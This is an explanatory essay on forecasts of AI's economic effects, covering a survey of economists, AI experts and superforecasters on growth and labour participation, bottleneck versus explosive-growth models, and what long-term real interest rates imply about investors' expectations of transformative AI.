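The forecasting page displayed past growth prominently, and Karger and colleagues concede that this may have drawn people's answers towards it. The scenarios also stop in 2030, so anyone forecasting 2050 had to imagine the following twenty years of AI on their own.

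### What each group expects

The probabilities below are averages and the other figures are medians.

| Group | Chance of rapid progress | Growth 2045–49 | Growth 2045–49 if progress is rapid | Participation 2050 | Participation 2050 if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 16% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 59.7% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 13% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
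| Public | 18% | 3.0% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 58.0% |

Every group's median growth forecast for 2025–2029 was 2.4 or 2.5 percent. The economists gave moderate or rapid progress a combined probability of 61 percent, but they forecast growth barely above the 2.4 percent average of the previous five years.

The economists' forecast is bolder than it looks, because official forecasters expect growth to slow. Of nine other forecasts for 2025–2029, eight lie between 1.9 and 2.1 percent. Only the White House budget office's forecast, at 2.8 percent, is higher than the economists'. The paper's abstract gives typical baselines of 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run. The two long-range forecasts that Karger and colleagues chart are lower still, at 1.3 and 1.6 percent. The economists expect growth in the late 2040s to be about one percentage point higher than these official and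 private baselines.

The economists expect part of the gain to come from total factor productivity, the growth in output that more labour and capital cannot explain. Their median forecast is 1.2 percent a year by 2030 and 1.5 percent by 2050, while the Congressional Budget Office expects about 0.8 and 1.1 percent. Computers and the internet raised this growth rate by perhaps 0.65 percentage points in the late 1990s. AI would add about half as much by 2030 and about as much by 2050, according to the economists' figures.

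If AI progresses rapidly, the economists expect GDP to reach $54.7 trillion in 2050, a quarter more than the $43.7 trillion in their unconditional forecast. They also expect labor force participation to fall to 55 percent, from 62.6 percent at the start of 2025. They expect it to fall to 59.2 percent even if AI progress is slow, so faster AI accounts for about 4.2 points of the fall. Among 270 million adults, that is about 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round down to 10 million lost jobs.

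The US has had similar rates of growth and labor force participation before. Growth averaged 4.1 percent from 1951 to 1973, and participation was below 60 percent in the 1960s, when fewer women had paid jobs. Every group's median forecast is far below the 30 percent annual growth that Davidson called explosive. A median can be low even when a large minority expects much faster growth, but three-quarters of the economists forecast growth of 4.5 percent or less if AI progress is rapid. The AI experts were more divided, and a quarter of them forecast 10 percent or more.

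The Forecasting Research Institute's summary post, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, gives a growth forecast of 3.5 percent under rapid progress, while the paper's abstract gives around 4 percent. The post's figure covers only the economists. The abstract's figure is for "experts" and probably comes from pooling the economists with the AI experts, which gives a median of 4.0 percent. The economists' own median was also 4.0 percent before reweighting. Reweighting lowered it because experienced and North American economists, who were scarce in the sample, tended to give lower forecasts.

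### Whether the forecasts add up

An unconditional forecast should average over the scenarios. If the economists give slow, moderate and rapid progress probabilities of 38.6, 47.4 and 14.0 percent, and expect growth in the late 2040s of 2.0, 2.8 and 3.5 percent respectively, their overall forecast should be

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.8 + 0.140 × 3.5 = 2.6 percent.

They said 2.5. The same calculation for every group gives the following.

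| Group | Stated, 2025–29 | Weighted average | Stated, 2045–49 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 2.8% | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.6% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.6% | 3.0% | 2.9% |

Only the AI experts' forecasts are far from what the averaging rule gives. This may not be a mistake, because the rule holds for means and these figures are medians, which a small chance of enormous growth hardly changes. AI experts are the group most likely to believe there is such a chance. Their forecasts also varied the most, and the medians of a group's forecasts need not combine the way one person's forecasts do.

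The close match elsewhere is weaker evidence of careful thought than it seems, because Karger and colleagues checked the answers for contradictions and invited people to revise them. Some contradictions remained in the ranges people gave. For example, someone might give rapid progress a 30 percent chance and expect growth of 8 percent if it happens, but also say that growth will almost certainly be between 2 and 3 percent. No forecast for the other scenarios can make these answers consistent. Conflicts of this kind appeared in 16 percent of the economists' growth forecasts for 2050 and 40 percent of the public's.

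The economists can expect both impressive AI and ordinary growth because they think even rapid progress would add only about one percentage point to growth. A 14 percent chance of one extra point raises the mean forecast by 0.14 points, too little to notice when people round to the nearest half point. If they expected 30 percent growth under rapid progress, their mean forecast would rise to 6.3 percent.

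### Disagreement about AI or about economics

Published forecasts differ far more than the survey's medians. The Nobel Prize-winning economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth. The same year, Anton Korinek modelled an economy after AGI in which productivity could grow by more than 18 percent a year. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, by the economist Tom Cunningham (2025), tabulates forecasts of extra annual growth, including 1.5 points from Goldman Sachs and 2.8 points from Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, both published in 2023.

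Cunningham concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". He thought forecasters differed mainly over how fast AI would improve, and much less over how quickly companies would adopt it or how well it could replace human services. Acemoglu and Korinek fit this account, since Acemoglu considered AI roughly like today's and Korinek considered AGI. If Cunningham is right, it is hard to expect both AGI soon and modest growth, because the modest forecasts come from people who doubt that AI will get that far.

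The survey allows a test, since all the respondents forecast growth for the same three scenarios. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' probability distributions and divided the variance of the result (the average squared distance from the mean) into four parts. The first two concern growth once the level of AI is known, and the last two concern which level arrives.

| Source of variance in economists' growth forecasts | Share, 2025–29 | Share, 2045–49 | Standard deviation, 2025–29 |
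|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth, given the AI | 78.7% | 75.3% | 1.33 points |
| Disagreement between economists about growth, given the AI | 16.1% | 19.4% | 0.60 points |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the AI | 4.9% | 5.0% | 0.33 points |
| Disagreement between economists about the AI | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.08 points |

Disagreement about the economic effects of a given level of AI accounts for over fifty times as much variance as disagreement about how far AI will progress. Karger and colleagues conclude that Cunningham was wrong about which disagreement is larger. Both are small compared with individual economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts.

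The 0.3 percent is so small partly because of what the economists believe. Disagreement about AI affects the growth forecast only through the difference that AI makes, so its variance is

(growth under rapid progress − growth otherwise)² × variance of the probabilities that economists give to rapid progress.

For 2025–2029, the difference in mean growth is about one point and the standard deviation of the probabilities is about 8 percentage points, which multiply to 0.08 points of growth. If the economists thought rapid progress would add ten points, the same disagreement about AI would account for 0.8 points, more than their current disagreement about economics.

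In an invented example in the paper, one forecaster gives rapid AI progress a 40 percent probability and expects 8 percent growth if it happens, while another gives it a 10 percent probability and expects 6 percent growth. Both expect growth of about 2 percent otherwise. Disagreement about AI then accounts for 11 percent of the variance and disagreement about economics for only 3 percent. The survey's result therefore holds for people who think very capable AI would change growth only a little, but does not carry over to disagreements between people who expect a large change.

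Karger and colleagues also define disagreement about AI too narrowly. They had no ranges for slow and moderate progress, so they combined the two, and any disagreement over which is more likely counts as disagreement about economics. The economists disagreed widely on this. A quarter gave slow progress a probability of 17 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 60 percent or more. But their median growth forecasts for the two scenarios in 2025–2029 are only 0.6 percentage points apart. A rough calculation suggests that counting this as disagreement about AI would shift about 2 percent of the variance, which is not enough to change the conclusion.

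A third difficulty, harder to measure, is that two people who assume "rapid progress" may have different machines in mind, one that barely fits the description and one that far exceeds it. Karger and colleagues admit that this would make some disagreement about AI look like disagreement about economics, although the written explanations suggested to them that most people read the scenarios the same way. That is more reassuring for 2030 than for 2050, when one respondent may be imagining the AI of 2030 with better software and another something like a singularity.

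A comparison between the groups still counts against Cunningham. The AI experts and the economists nearly agreed on the probability of rapid progress, at 16 and 14 percent. But under rapid progress the AI experts expect growth of 5.3 percent in the late 2040s, nearly two points more than the economists. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute also asked its standing panel a shorter version of the questions. The median economist on that panel gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, twice the median in the main survey, but forecast much the same growth in 2030 under each scenario as the main survey did.

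### The case for modest growth

In their written explanations, economists most often said that new technology takes decades to raise productivity, and gave electricity, cars and personal computers as examples. Some pointed to an ageing population, lower immigration and trade wars, and others to the years it takes to build power stations, data centres and robot factories. Several noted that no developed economy has ever kept up growth of 10 percent a year.

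The steady historical trend is stronger evidence than it may seem, because the long-run growth rate of US output per head, 1.9 percent a year, already includes the effects of electricity, the car and the computer. It may take an invention as large as AI every few decades just to keep growth at that rate.

Bottlenecks can limit how much automation raises output. Suppose that all production requires a hundred tasks in fixed proportions, each using the same amount of labour. If machines take over 25 of them at negligible cost and the workers move to the other 75, output rises by a third, to 100/75 of its old level. Making the machines a thousand times faster would add nothing, because people would still do the other 75 tasks at the old speed. In general, automating a share *a* of the work multiplies output by 1/(1 − *a*). The table shows growth with this gain spread evenly over 20 or 40 years,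 on top of underlying growth of 2 percent.

| Share of work automated | Output multiplied by | Annual growth if it takes 20 years | Annual growth if it takes 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.33 | 3.5% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 2 | 5.6% | 3.8% |
| 90% | 10 | 14.4% | 8.0% |

In the model, automating a quarter of all work over twenty years raises growth to 3.5 percent, the same as the economists' median under rapid progress. Growth falls back to 2 percent once the change is complete. This assumes that every displaced worker moves to one of the remaining tasks. If some stop working instead, as the economists expect, the gain is smaller.

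The economists' other answers suggest that they expect a world much like this one, where most people still have jobs and AI is mainly a tool that helps them. If AI progresses rapidly, they expect care and service jobs to grow from 46 percent of the labour force in 2025 to 57 percent in 2050, which is consistent with people moving to work that machines have not taken over. They also expect workers to use generative AI for 62 percent of their working hours by 2050.

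But in the scenario, machines can do far more than a quarter of today's work. By 2030, AI outperforms every freelance programmer, manages companies as well as highly competent chief executives and repairs plumbing, all for no more than a person would cost. For growth to stay at 3.5 percent, something must keep most of this ability out of use for twenty years. Laws could do this, or customers who insist on a human nurse or teacher. Slow adoption alone is not enough, because even if automating 90 percent of work took forty years, growth would still be 8 percent.

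### The case for explosive growth

The argument for much faster growth draws on a longer history. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) notes that growth per head in the leading economies has been steady for 150 years, but growth of total world output has accelerated enormously over the last 10,000. For most of that time, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. Machines that can replace workers would restore it, because companies can build more of them whenever output rises.

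Suppose machines can do every job, including making more machines. A dollar's worth of machines produces 40 cents of output a year, the owners reinvest half of it, and 5 percent of the machines wear out annually. The stock of machines then grows by 20 − 5 = 15 percent a year, and output grows at the same rate without any extra workers. Such growth would be extraordinary, but its rate would be constant and only half of Davidson's threshold.

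Suppose the machines also do research, and each doubling of their stock raises the output of each dollar's worth of machines by 20 percent. For simplicity, each growth rate in the table stays constant until the next doubling.

| Doublings so far | Output per dollar of machines | Growth of machine stock | Growth of output | Years to next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.40 | 15% | 19% | 5.0 |
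| 1 | $0.48 | 19% | 25% | 4.0 |
| 2 | $0.58 | 24% | 31% | 3.2 |
| 3 | $0.69 | 30% | 39% | 2.7 |
| 4 | $0.83 | 36% | 48% | 2.2 |

Growth passes 30 percent after nine years and keeps rising, which requires both replacing workers and automating research. Without the research, growth stays at 15 percent. If research still needed human scientists, the number of scientists would limit it.

The result depends on invented figures, especially the 40 cents. If a dollar's worth of machines produced only 15 cents a year, the stock would initially grow at 2.5 percent a year and take 28 years to double for the first time. In the rapid scenario, machines need only cost no more than people, and machines that merely matched human costs would multiply slowly. The case for an explosion therefore depends on machines becoming much cheaper than the workers they replace.

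The explosive model also requires machines to do practically everything. If a tenth of all work must stay human, output cannot rise more than tenfold, however many machines there are. An economy growing at 30 percent a year would reach that ceiling in about nine years and then slow down again. Growth in both models therefore depends most on how much essential work people will still have to do, which is most of the economy in the bottleneck model and none of it in the explosive one.

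Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections to explosive growth and found most unlikely to be decisive, but they still thought high confidence in explosive growth was unwarranted. That seems fair, because a single bottleneck in something essential is enough to hold growth down, and a sceptic needs to be right about only one. But the sceptic also has to explain why the bottleneck would last, since removing a shortage that holds back a tenfold rise in output would be very profitable.

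The survey's growth questions cover 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, so they could miss a short explosion in growth, such as a boom from 2033 to 2042. One economist wrote that growth in the late 2040s would be much lower if companies had finished adopting AI by 2045. But the gap between the two periods probably explains little of why the forecasts are low. According to one participant, the standing panel's question covered the whole period from 2030 to 2050, and the median economist there still forecast only 4 percent a year under rapid progress.

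### A participant who forecast 32 percent

That participant was Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster and was shocked by how far his forecasts were from everyone else's. His blog post, Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), gives the answers he sent to the standing panel, because he had kept no record of his answers to the main survey. He put the probability of rapid progress at 49 percent and of slow progress at 3 percent. His median forecast for growth from 2030 to 2050 was 32 percent a year, with a 10th percentile of 11 percent and a 90th percentile of 85 percent.

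At 32 percent annual growth, the economy would be about 260 times as large in 2050 as in 2030. Even at his 10th percentile it would be eight times as large, compared with 1.6 times at the economists' 2.5 percent.

McCluskey believes that more people means more output, and that human-level AI would be equivalent to very rapid population growth. How fast factories could build robots would then limit growth, and he thinks manufacturing can grow by well over 20 percent a year. He also thinks the usual models of how technology spreads would matter much less, because capable AI could create and mostly run new companies that make the old ones obsolete. If so, how fast AI spreads depends partly on how capable it is, and the distinction Karger and colleagues make between AI and its economic effects stops making sense for forecasts more than about ten years ahead.

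His own answers show how much the scenarios leave open. He expected machines to replace most human labour in the 2030s whether progress up to 2030 was moderate or rapid, with only a couple of years between the two dates. He suspects that other participants assumed AI would improve quickly until 2030 and then stop, which let them avoid strange forecasts. He quotes one economist who entered 20 percent growth for a "material utopia for all" and added that such numbers become somewhat meaningless.

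McCluskey also doubts that the survey reached typical AI researchers. He would have expected typical researchers to forecast growth in 2050 five or ten times as high as the survey's AI experts did. The organisers' list had 2,209 people in the industry before duplicates were removed, and 30 of them took part. He wonders whether those who saw the least happening at work had the most time for an eight-hour questionnaire. This is plausible but unproven, and the opposite bias is also possible, because people with strong views about AI may be keener to share them.

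He thinks many of the survey's forecasts will turn out too cautious by a factor of about ten. His own forecast depends on every condition of the explosive model holding for twenty years, with no essential task left to people and no government willing to slow the process. He gives growth below 11 percent only a 10 percent chance, which is hard to justify when a bottleneck of the kind the economists describe would be enough to cause it. The economists make the opposite mistake by putting their 90th percentile for growth under rapid progress at 7 percent, which leaves little room for the possibility that machines able to do most jobs will actually do them.

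The growth figures for 2025–2029 are unlikely to settle the matter. The economists' median forecast is 2.0 percent if AI progress is slow and 3.3 percent if it is rapid. Their range under rapid progress is 1.2 to 5.5 percent, so almost any ordinary result would fit both scenarios. McCluskey does not expect AI's effect on the economy to become obvious until about the beginning of 2030.

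## Reading long-term interest rates: the argument of Chow, Halperin and Mazlish

An investor who buys a thirty-year government bond ties up her money until the 2050s and can lose a great deal if she is wrong about growth, whereas an economist answering a growth survey risks little by being wrong. Whether the bond is a good purchase depends on how rich the investor will be when it matures, and on whether she will be alive. In January 2023 three economists, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, used this to work out what investors believe about transformative AI. In *AGI and the EMH*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, they argued that investors would demand far more interest than they were getting if they expected AI either to raise growth to 30 percent a year or to kill everyone.

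The argument concerns the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation. Since 1997 the US Treasury has sold inflation-indexed bonds, known as TIPS, whose yields provide a market measure of the real rate without requiring an estimate of expected inflation. The measure is imperfect because the yields also include some compensation for risk and thin trading.

### Why abundance and extinction both raise rates

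Economists start from a formula they call the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + γg.

Here r is the yearly real interest rate, g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and ρ is impatience, the rate at which people discount the future simply because it is later. γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If γ is 0, an extra dollar is worth as much to a rich person as to a poor one. If γ is 1, which economists call log utility, someone who spends twice as much values an extra dollar half as much, and if γ is 2, a quarter as much.

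Suppose a woman has log utility and impatience of 1 percent a year, the values Chow and colleagues use. If she expects to spend 2 percent more next year than this year, she will lend a dollar only if she gets back 1.02 × 1.01, or $1.03, an interest rate of 3 percent. If she knows she will spend 30 percent more, she will want 1.30 × 1.01, or $1.31, an interest rate of 31 percent. At any lower rate, she would rather borrow and enjoy some of next year's wealth now. This wish to spread spending over time is called consumption smoothing. When nearly everyone wants to borrow and few want to lend, the interest rate rises until borrowing and lending match.

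Extinction raises the rate for a different reason. In an example from the post, there is a 50 percent chance that humanity dies out next year, and otherwise incomes stay the same. Someone who borrows $10 at zero interest then expects to repay only $5 on average, so borrowing is a bargain until the rate reaches 100 percent. A small yearly extinction risk δ raises the rate by about δ:

r = ρ + δ + γg.

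Uncertainty about growth works in the opposite direction. Suppose a worker thinks that AI is equally likely to raise his spending by 30 percent next year or to cut it by 20 percent. On average he will be 5 percent richer, and if that were certain he would want 6 percent interest. But an extra dollar would be worth much more to him in the bad case (1/0.8, or 1.25 times its present value) than in the good case (1/1.3, or 0.77 times). The two average to about 1.01, so he would lend at an interest rate of roughly zero. If the logarithm of consumption growth follows a bell curve with mean g and variance v, the full formula is

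r = ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²v.

The last term can be large. Wachter and Wachter estimate that technology companies' spending on AI implies future growth of about 7 percent a year, with substantial risk. Under the simple Ramsey rule with log utility, an increase in growth from 2 to 7 percent would raise the interest rate by five percentage points. In Wachter and Wachter's model, which separates dislike of risk from the wish to smooth consumption over time, the risk-free rate rises by only about half a point.

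### A bond that pays in thirty years

Money might lose all its value in a singularity. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, point out that a bond could be worth nothing to its holder after extinction, because nobody is left to spend the money, or in a world without scarcity, because nobody needs it.

Suppose a bond pays $1,000 in thirty years and nothing before then. If nobody thought a singularity possible, investors would accept a yield of 2 percent a year and pay $549 for it. If they think there is a 20 percent chance that the $1,000 will be worthless to them when it comes, they will pay only 80 percent as much, or $439. At that price the bond yields 2.74 percent. In general, a credence p in a singularity within the thirty years raises the yearly yield by

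−ln(1 − p)/30.

| Credence in a singularity within 30 years | Rise in the 30-year yield |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 points |
| 5% | 0.17 points |
| 10% | 0.35 points |
| 20% | 0.74 points |
| 50% | 2.31 points |
| 90% | 7.68 points |

Small credences barely change the yield. An investor whose credence rises from 1 to 10 percent will ask for only a third of a percentage point more. During 2022, the US thirty-year real yield rose by two percentage points, from −0.4 to 1.6 percent, which Chow and colleagues attribute to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. The formula gives a rise of the same size when credence goes from zero to 45 percent. Low yields are therefore evidence against a high credence, but they are little help in distinguishing 1 percent from 10.

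The effect is small even though the growth at stake is large, because a bond is valuable only in futures where its owner can use the money, and here that means the future with ordinary growth. If there is a 5 percent chance that consumption grows by 30 percent a year for thirty years, and it otherwise grows by 2 percent, mean consumption at the end is about 133 times today's, equivalent to steady growth of nearly 18 percent a year. Putting that growth rate into the Ramsey rule would give interest rates near 19 percent. But the chance of a boom lowers the value of the bond by just 5 percent.

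### The estimate of January 2023

Chow and colleagues used a fuller model, in which money keeps some value after AI arrives. They took yearly probabilities of transformative AI arriving from a 2022 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra: 2 percent a year until 2030, then 3 percent until 2036 and 4 percent until 2052. They assumed that transformative AI would have a 15 percent chance of killing everyone and an 85 percent chance of raising growth from 1.8 to 30 percent a year. The model gave a real interest rate of 2.8 percent with no chance of transformative AI, and a thirty-year rate of 5.9 percent with Cotra's probabilities.

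They then varied the dates. The last column below applies the simple bond formula to the same probabilities.

| Assumed chance of transformative AI | Chance within 30 years | Rise in 30-year rate, their model | Rise from the bond formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 15% | 0.5 points | 0.6 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 30% | 1.1 points | 1.2 points |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra) | 63% | 3.1 points | 3.3 points |
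| 50% by 2032 | 88% | 6.5 points | 6.9 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 98% | 13.0 points | 13.9 points |

The two agree closely because 30 percent growth soon makes an extra dollar worth very little to people. After ten years of such growth, a person with log utility values it at one-fourteenth of what it was worth before. For the same reason, the rate depends little on whether AI makes people rich or kills them. When Chow and colleagues raised the assumed probability of extinction, given transformative AI, from 0 to 100 percent, the thirty-year rate rose only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent.

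At the end of 2022, the actual thirty-year rate was 1.6 percent, and real rates in the paper's data had never gone above 5 percent. In the autumn of 2021, Britain sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4 percent, so its buyers accepted a guaranteed loss of purchasing power. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors thought transformative AI very unlikely within ten years and did not seem to consider it especially likely within thirty to fifty.

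The conclusion about ten years is much stronger than the other one. Even without AI, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's model overstates rates, giving 2.8 percent when the actual figure is 1.6 percent, so they ask readers to look at the differences between scenarios instead. That is reasonable for a difference of 6.5 points, but less so for a difference of about one point, which is no larger than the model's known error.

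### Patient investors or a trillion-dollar mistake

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish give two readings of the low rates. If investors are right, people who expect transformative AI soon should forecast a later date. If investors are wrong, anyone who recognizes the mistake can profit from it.

Chow and colleagues prefer the first reading because of the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect available information, so nobody can reliably beat the market. If bonds were badly overpriced, investors would sell them until they weren't. When interest rates rise by one percentage point, a bond's price falls by roughly one percent for each year of its duration, the average time until it pays. Private investors held about $17 trillion of Treasury bonds with an average duration of four years. A three-point rise would therefore cut their value by about 12 percent, or $2 trillion,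 with over half of the loss falling on bonds with more than ten years to run. So if Cotra was right and the market was wrong, investors could have made about a trillion dollars from long-term bonds alone.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also cite cases where prices revealed something before the public knew it. After the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, share prices seem to have indicated which firm was responsible before any official finding. When the United States tested hydrogen bombs in 1954, shares in lithium producers rose by 461 percent, and the economist Armen Alchian correctly inferred that the bombs contained lithium. But in both cases some people already knew the answer. Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, so insiders have no secret that their trading could reveal.

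One reader of the post doubted that bond prices reflect any opinion about AI. Share prices are good at predicting a company's success because many traders study its products and markets, but he thought that no comparable effort went into AI and interest rates, and that traders' heads "don't contain any probability for transformative AI". Others replied that AI was hardly an obscure subject, and that traders miss profits by ignoring an important probability, just as they do by misjudging it. Another comment helps explain why interest rates might not reflect AI even if some traders have thought about it. It said that Jane Street, a trading firm where many people had read about AI risk, does not make bets on interest rates that may take years to pay off, so an employee who wanted to make one would have to leave and raise hundreds of millions of dollars elsewhere.

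The efficient market hypothesis also cannot be tested by itself, as the economist Eugene Fama showed in 1970. Judging whether a price is right requires a model of the right price, so a mismatch can mean that either the market or the model is wrong. Low bond yields could therefore also mean that investors expect transformative AI but still don't want higher interest, a third reading that the post treats only briefly.

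Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who used ten conditions to estimate a 0.4 percent chance of AGI by 2043, treated the evidence from interest rates less carefully. They cited a one-year real rate of 1.2 percent in May 2023 and called it "utterly at odds" with AGI within twenty years. But a one-year bond matures nineteen years before that period ends, so its yield could stay low even if investors were sure that AGI would come in 2040. The relevant rate is the thirty-year rate of 1.6 percent, which they also cite.

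### What past rates and past dangers show

To test whether the formula describes real bond markets, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, compared ten-year real rates with professional forecasts of ten-year growth in up to 89 countries. They used long-term rates because short-term rates can mislead. When a central bank raises short-term rates to fight inflation, growth falls, so high rates temporarily coincide with low growth.

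In countries with inflation-linked bonds, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that real interest rates were about 0.6 percentage points higher for each extra point of expected growth. The difference was about 0.2 points when they instead calculated real rates by subtracting forecast inflation from ordinary bond yields, which let them include many more countries. Their preferred tests, which compare changes in rates with changes in forecasts, give estimates between roughly 0.2 and 1. The average across the tests is 0.53, which is also an estimate of γ.

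The relationship has the expected sign, but differences in expected growth explained only 1 to 27 percent of the variation in real rates, and 10 percent or less in the tests based on changes. Chow and colleagues say that higher growth expectations cause higher rates, but in the November 2023 version, the section meant to show this by using patent announcements as surprises about growth still read "In progress". Growth and interest rates both drift slowly over decades, so many of the data points nearly repeat one another. If γ is 0.53, a rise in expected growth from 2 to 30 percent would add about 15 percentage points to interest rates, compared with 28 under log utility. Either increase would be unmistakable, but both estimates extrapolate far beyond the data, since no country in the sample had expected growth anywhere near 30 percent.

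There is no direct evidence on how investors respond to extinction risk, since they have never lived through a measurable change in it, so Chow and colleagues turn to studies of individuals. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi, people there could expect to live longer, and they saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. People do seem to invest less in the future when they expect to die sooner. Research on the fear of nuclear war during the Cold War would be closer to the question, but the post describes it as showing that frightened people saved less, while the paper describes most of it as showing that they saved more. It can't be used to support either side until that discrepancy is resolved.

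### Bets that pay too late

An investor who expects transformative AI soon can bet on it by selling long-term bonds short, which means borrowing them, selling them, and buying them back later at what she hopes is a lower price. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has written that he made such a bet. Chow and colleagues calculate that a fund of inflation-linked bonds with a duration of 20 years would lose 60 percent if rates rose by three points. (That is a first approximation, and the exact loss would be closer to 45 percent.)

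A bet on the singularity can pay out too late to be useful. Imagine a contract that pays a million dollars the day after a singularity. By then its holder is either dead or so rich that a million dollars makes no difference, so the contract is worthless to him. Nobody should buy it in any earlier year either, except in the hope of reselling it to someone more foolish. A bet on rising interest rates has the same problem if rates rise only when the singularity comes. It is worth making only if other investors change their minds early enough for the winner to enjoy the profit.

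Chow and colleagues accept that this could happen, but say that anyone who refuses to bet for this reason must believe both that AI will take over almost overnight and that investors won't see it coming. If AI improves over several years, there should be a period in which rates have risen and money still matters. They also recommend that a person who expects to be rich or dead borrow at today's low rates and spend the money now, on charity if she likes. This works even if other investors never change their minds.

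Borrowing avoids the problem of timing, but even a billionaire who doubled his consumption would make no visible difference to global saving. For world interest rates to rise this way, something like tens of millions of savers would have to spend more. If informed traders have little reason to bet and too little desire to spend, the thirty-year yield mostly reflects what ordinary savers and pension funds expect. It would still show that few of them expect a singularity, but it would no longer give a well-informed person a reason to abandon her own forecast, since it would not reflect the views of people like her. This objection weakens the appeal to market efficiency but does not affect the interest-rate equation.

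### What a dollar would be worth afterwards

The bond example assumes that money is worthless after a singularity. If a dollar is instead worth w times as much to the bondholder after a singularity as it would be in an ordinary future, the yield rises by −ln(1 − p + pw)/30.

| Value of a dollar afterwards (w) | Change in yield at 20% credence | Change in yield at 50% credence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (worthless) | +0.7 points | +2.3 points |
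| ½ | +0.4 points | +1.0 points |
| 1 (no change) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.6 points | −1.4 points |

If a dollar is worth as much to its holder after the singularity as before, yields contain no information about the singularity, and if it is worth more, an approaching singularity lowers them. The most serious objections to the argument are reasons to think that the value of a dollar after the singularity might not be close to zero.

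Nicholas Decker gives one exception to the argument that expected growth raises interest rates, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* Growth brings better and new goods as well as more of the same ones. Televisions, for example, have become both cheaper and much better. If AI leaves prices where they are and makes everything much better, each dollar will buy more satisfaction in the future than it does today, and people should save more. Chow and colleagues grant the point in their paper and cite a model by the economist Philip Trammell in which new goods keep an extra dollar valuable however rich people become. They also mention a second exception. If people care only about how much they consume compared with everyone else, growth that benefits everyone equally gives nobody a reason to save less. Neither exception applies to the risk of extinction,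 which would still raise rates.

A commenter on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* replies that, through history, new goods have slowed but not reversed the fall in the value of an extra dollar as people get richer. Americans today can buy antibiotics and air travel, which were unavailable in 1870, yet a dollar still means less to a rich American than to a poor one. He expects most investors to assume that this will still hold after AI, so low rates remain evidence that investors don't expect AGI soon, though they don't give an exact probability. He accepts that longer life could be an exception, because someone who thinks money will buy an extra century of health in 2050 has an excellent reason to save for it.

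### Two models by the same economist

The value of a dollar also depends on who holds the bonds. With log utility, a dollar is worth twice as much (w = 2) to a worker whom AI leaves with half the spending he would otherwise have had. In their January 2023 post, Chow and colleagues considered unequal gains but gave them little weight. They argued that prices reflect investors' views in proportion to their wealth, so even if only a small elite expects to become very rich, its wish to borrow will still push rates up. They also doubted that the economy could grow by 30 percent a year without most people benefiting.

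Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has since modelled unequal gains twice, with opposite results. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that AI will replace all human labour and that the wages will go to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share of the AI labour depends on how much capital it owns when transformative AI arrives. In his main case, a household with 10 percent more capital gets 10 percent more AI labour.

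Every household therefore wants to own as much capital as possible before that day. A bond gives no claim on AI labour, so nobody will hold one unless it pays much more interest. The table shows the rates at the start, years before any breakthrough.

| Forecast of AI's arrival | Competition for AI labour? | One-year rate | Thirty-year rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | No | 3.1% | 7.2% |
| Cotra | Yes | 9.9% | 12.2% |
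| Metaculus | No | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Metaculus | Yes | 16.3% | 12.5% |

The rows without competition correspond to the model of Chow and colleagues, leaving out extinction. In these rows, one-year rates barely rise above the 2.8 percent that the model gives with no AI, which makes them a poor guide to a distant event. Competition more than triples these rates. It also produces savings rates of around 80 percent, which Maresca calls extreme. Since every household saves equally hard, none ends up with a larger share, even though all have given up most of their consumption.

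If this model were right, actual rates of 2 or 3 percent would be even stronger evidence against an early transition than Chow and colleagues supposed. But the result depends on treating bonds differently from other wealth. If households could also use bonds to secure AI labour, bonds would not need to pay extra, and the rush to save might push rates down.

Maresca's second model pushes long-term interest rates down. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year while the risk-free interest rate falls to nearly zero. The equity premium, the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe assets, rises from 6 percent to more than 20. Yields fall slightly at every maturity, even if companies adopt AI very quickly. As Andrews and Farboodi describe it, good news about AI shifts wealth towards households that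 own risky assets, while the households that determine the price of safe bonds expect to consume less. Those households value government bonds as insurance against losing their wages, so they will accept almost no interest on them.

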